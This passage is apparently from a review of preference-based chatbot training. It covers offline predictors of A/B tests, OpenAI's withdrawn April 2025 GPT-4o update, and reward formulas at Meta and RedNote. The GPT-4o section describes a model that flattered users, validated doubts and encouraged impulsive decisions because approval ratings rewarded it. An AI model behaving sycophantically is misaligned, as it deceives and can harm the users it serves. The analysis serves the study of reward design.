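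Specialising in social chat made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On one programming test, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%. Supervised training on social conversations may have caused some of this loss, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of training on human preferences.

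### Predicting what users will do

Live trials are slow and use up traffic, so companies want to predict their results. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average score from their heart model and the actual change in hearts across ten earlier chatbots. None of those chatbots had been trained on the score, which makes prediction easier.

Results for raw scores were less encouraging in a larger test at Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score candidate assistants' replies to a fixed set of prompts. They then compared its predictions with engagement over seven days in live experiments. In the main test of 113 comparisons between a candidate and the existing assistant, the raw score predicted the wrong direction 31 times, for example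 an increase where the trial found a clear fall.

Converting the score into a forecast with a formula fitted to earlier experiments removed all 31 of these errors. F1, which also counts missed effects, rose from 34.3 to 81.1. The team fixed the formula before the eight test experiments began, so their results could not have influenced it. The forecasts were better when the two assistants differed in general capability than when they were closely matched. Comparing closely matched assistants is the harder and more common problem for someone adjusting a reward. Li and colleagues use the forecasts to choose what to test and still require a randomised trial before launch.

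### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A randomised trial can also give a favourable result for a model that should not be released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts. They contain no experimental data, and the company has an interest in how people understand its mistakes, but they describe tests and decisions that outsiders could not have observed.

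In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published three days later, explains that the company's training combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written standards, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

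OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the reward signals, but a made-up example shows how putting more weight on user approval could make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while predicted user approval is 0.3 for the candid reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. With 20% of the weight on approval, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.56. With 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.54.

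Before OpenAI launched the model, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

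The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

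People liked the replies, so the A/B test probably measured their preference correctly. But a user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot reply that encourages them to send an angry message, then regret sending it a week later, and the rating will not reflect that regret.

The episode is therefore good evidence that immediate approval is a risky reward, but poor evidence about RLHF in general, since the version that OpenAI restored had also been through reinforcement learning with several reward signals and was less sycophantic. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that lacked only the new ratings signal. It is also unclear from the accounts how far the main signal depended on labellers' comparisons, and so whether those comparisons limited the flattery or contributed to it. The laboratory experiments on sycophancy are better suited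 to that question.

### Human preferences in current production training

Nie and colleagues found similar faults in the reactions of people using Meta's characters. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even if it led to a good answer, so models trained on their reactions scored long answers higher than questions. The share of positive reactions also varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a reward model could predict reactions from the type alone, without assessing the reply.

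Nie and colleagues therefore kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward for reinforcement learning. They used predicted user reactions only as an additional score when selecting replies for supervised fine-tuning. They could also filter the comparisons, for instance by removing pairs whose replies differed greatly in length or number of emojis, but filtering did not remove every bias. In one experiment, the reward model's input excluded emojis, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, apparently because the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages.

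People have a less direct role in training the search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe this system, which finds relevant posts and web pages and writes an answer from them, much like a summary of several documents. Its reward comes from fixed rules and language model judges. Scores for essentials such as factual support and correct format go into a factor B, and scores for qualities such as brevity and variety go into a weighted average U. The reward is

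R = B × U, where B = (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₘ)^(1/m) and bᵢ = (sᵢ + δ)/(1 + δ)

Each s is one of the m essential scores, from 0 to 1, and δ is a small positive number that keeps the calculation stable when a score is zero. Suppose there are three essential scores and δ is 0.05. A lively answer with a U of 0.9 that scores 0.1 for factual support and 1 for the other two has a B of about 0.52, so its reward is 0.47. A plainer answer with a U of 0.6 that scores 1 for all three gets a higher reward, 0.60. DeepMind's Sparrow combined preferences and rules in much the same way, but its preference score came from people choosing between replies.

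At RedNote, human experts check the automated judges that score answers. One group scores answers after seeing only the question and answer, as a user would. Another group also sees the judge's reasoning and the evidence it cites, which helps them catch plausible but made-up claims but may lead them to trust the judge too much. When the groups disagree, senior experts decide. RedNote uses these human judgements to correct the scoring system instead of asking people to compare every pair of training examples.

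In a live trial against the system then in use, the new model raised RedNote's "valid consumption rate", a measure of engagement with the answers, by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%. Fewer repeat searches could mean that more people found what they needed, but people who give up also stop searching. Neither figure measures how accurately the answers represented the posts. Because the trial compared complete systems, it also does not show how much the experts' work on the judges contributed.

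Practice in 2026 varies considerably. Meta's social chatbots still learn mainly from human comparisons, while RedNote uses people mainly to calibrate automatic judges. The Apertus models first went through a separate training stage with checkable rewards, then learned from comparisons made entirely by language models. These differences partly depend on the task. A program can check a format and a model can compare a claim with its source, but it is harder to write a rule for whether a fictional character is good company.

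Human labels also remain important for checking whether a reward model has improved, but a single label per pair can be too noisy to show this clearly, even when it is good enough for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each comparison in a set. Training raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.
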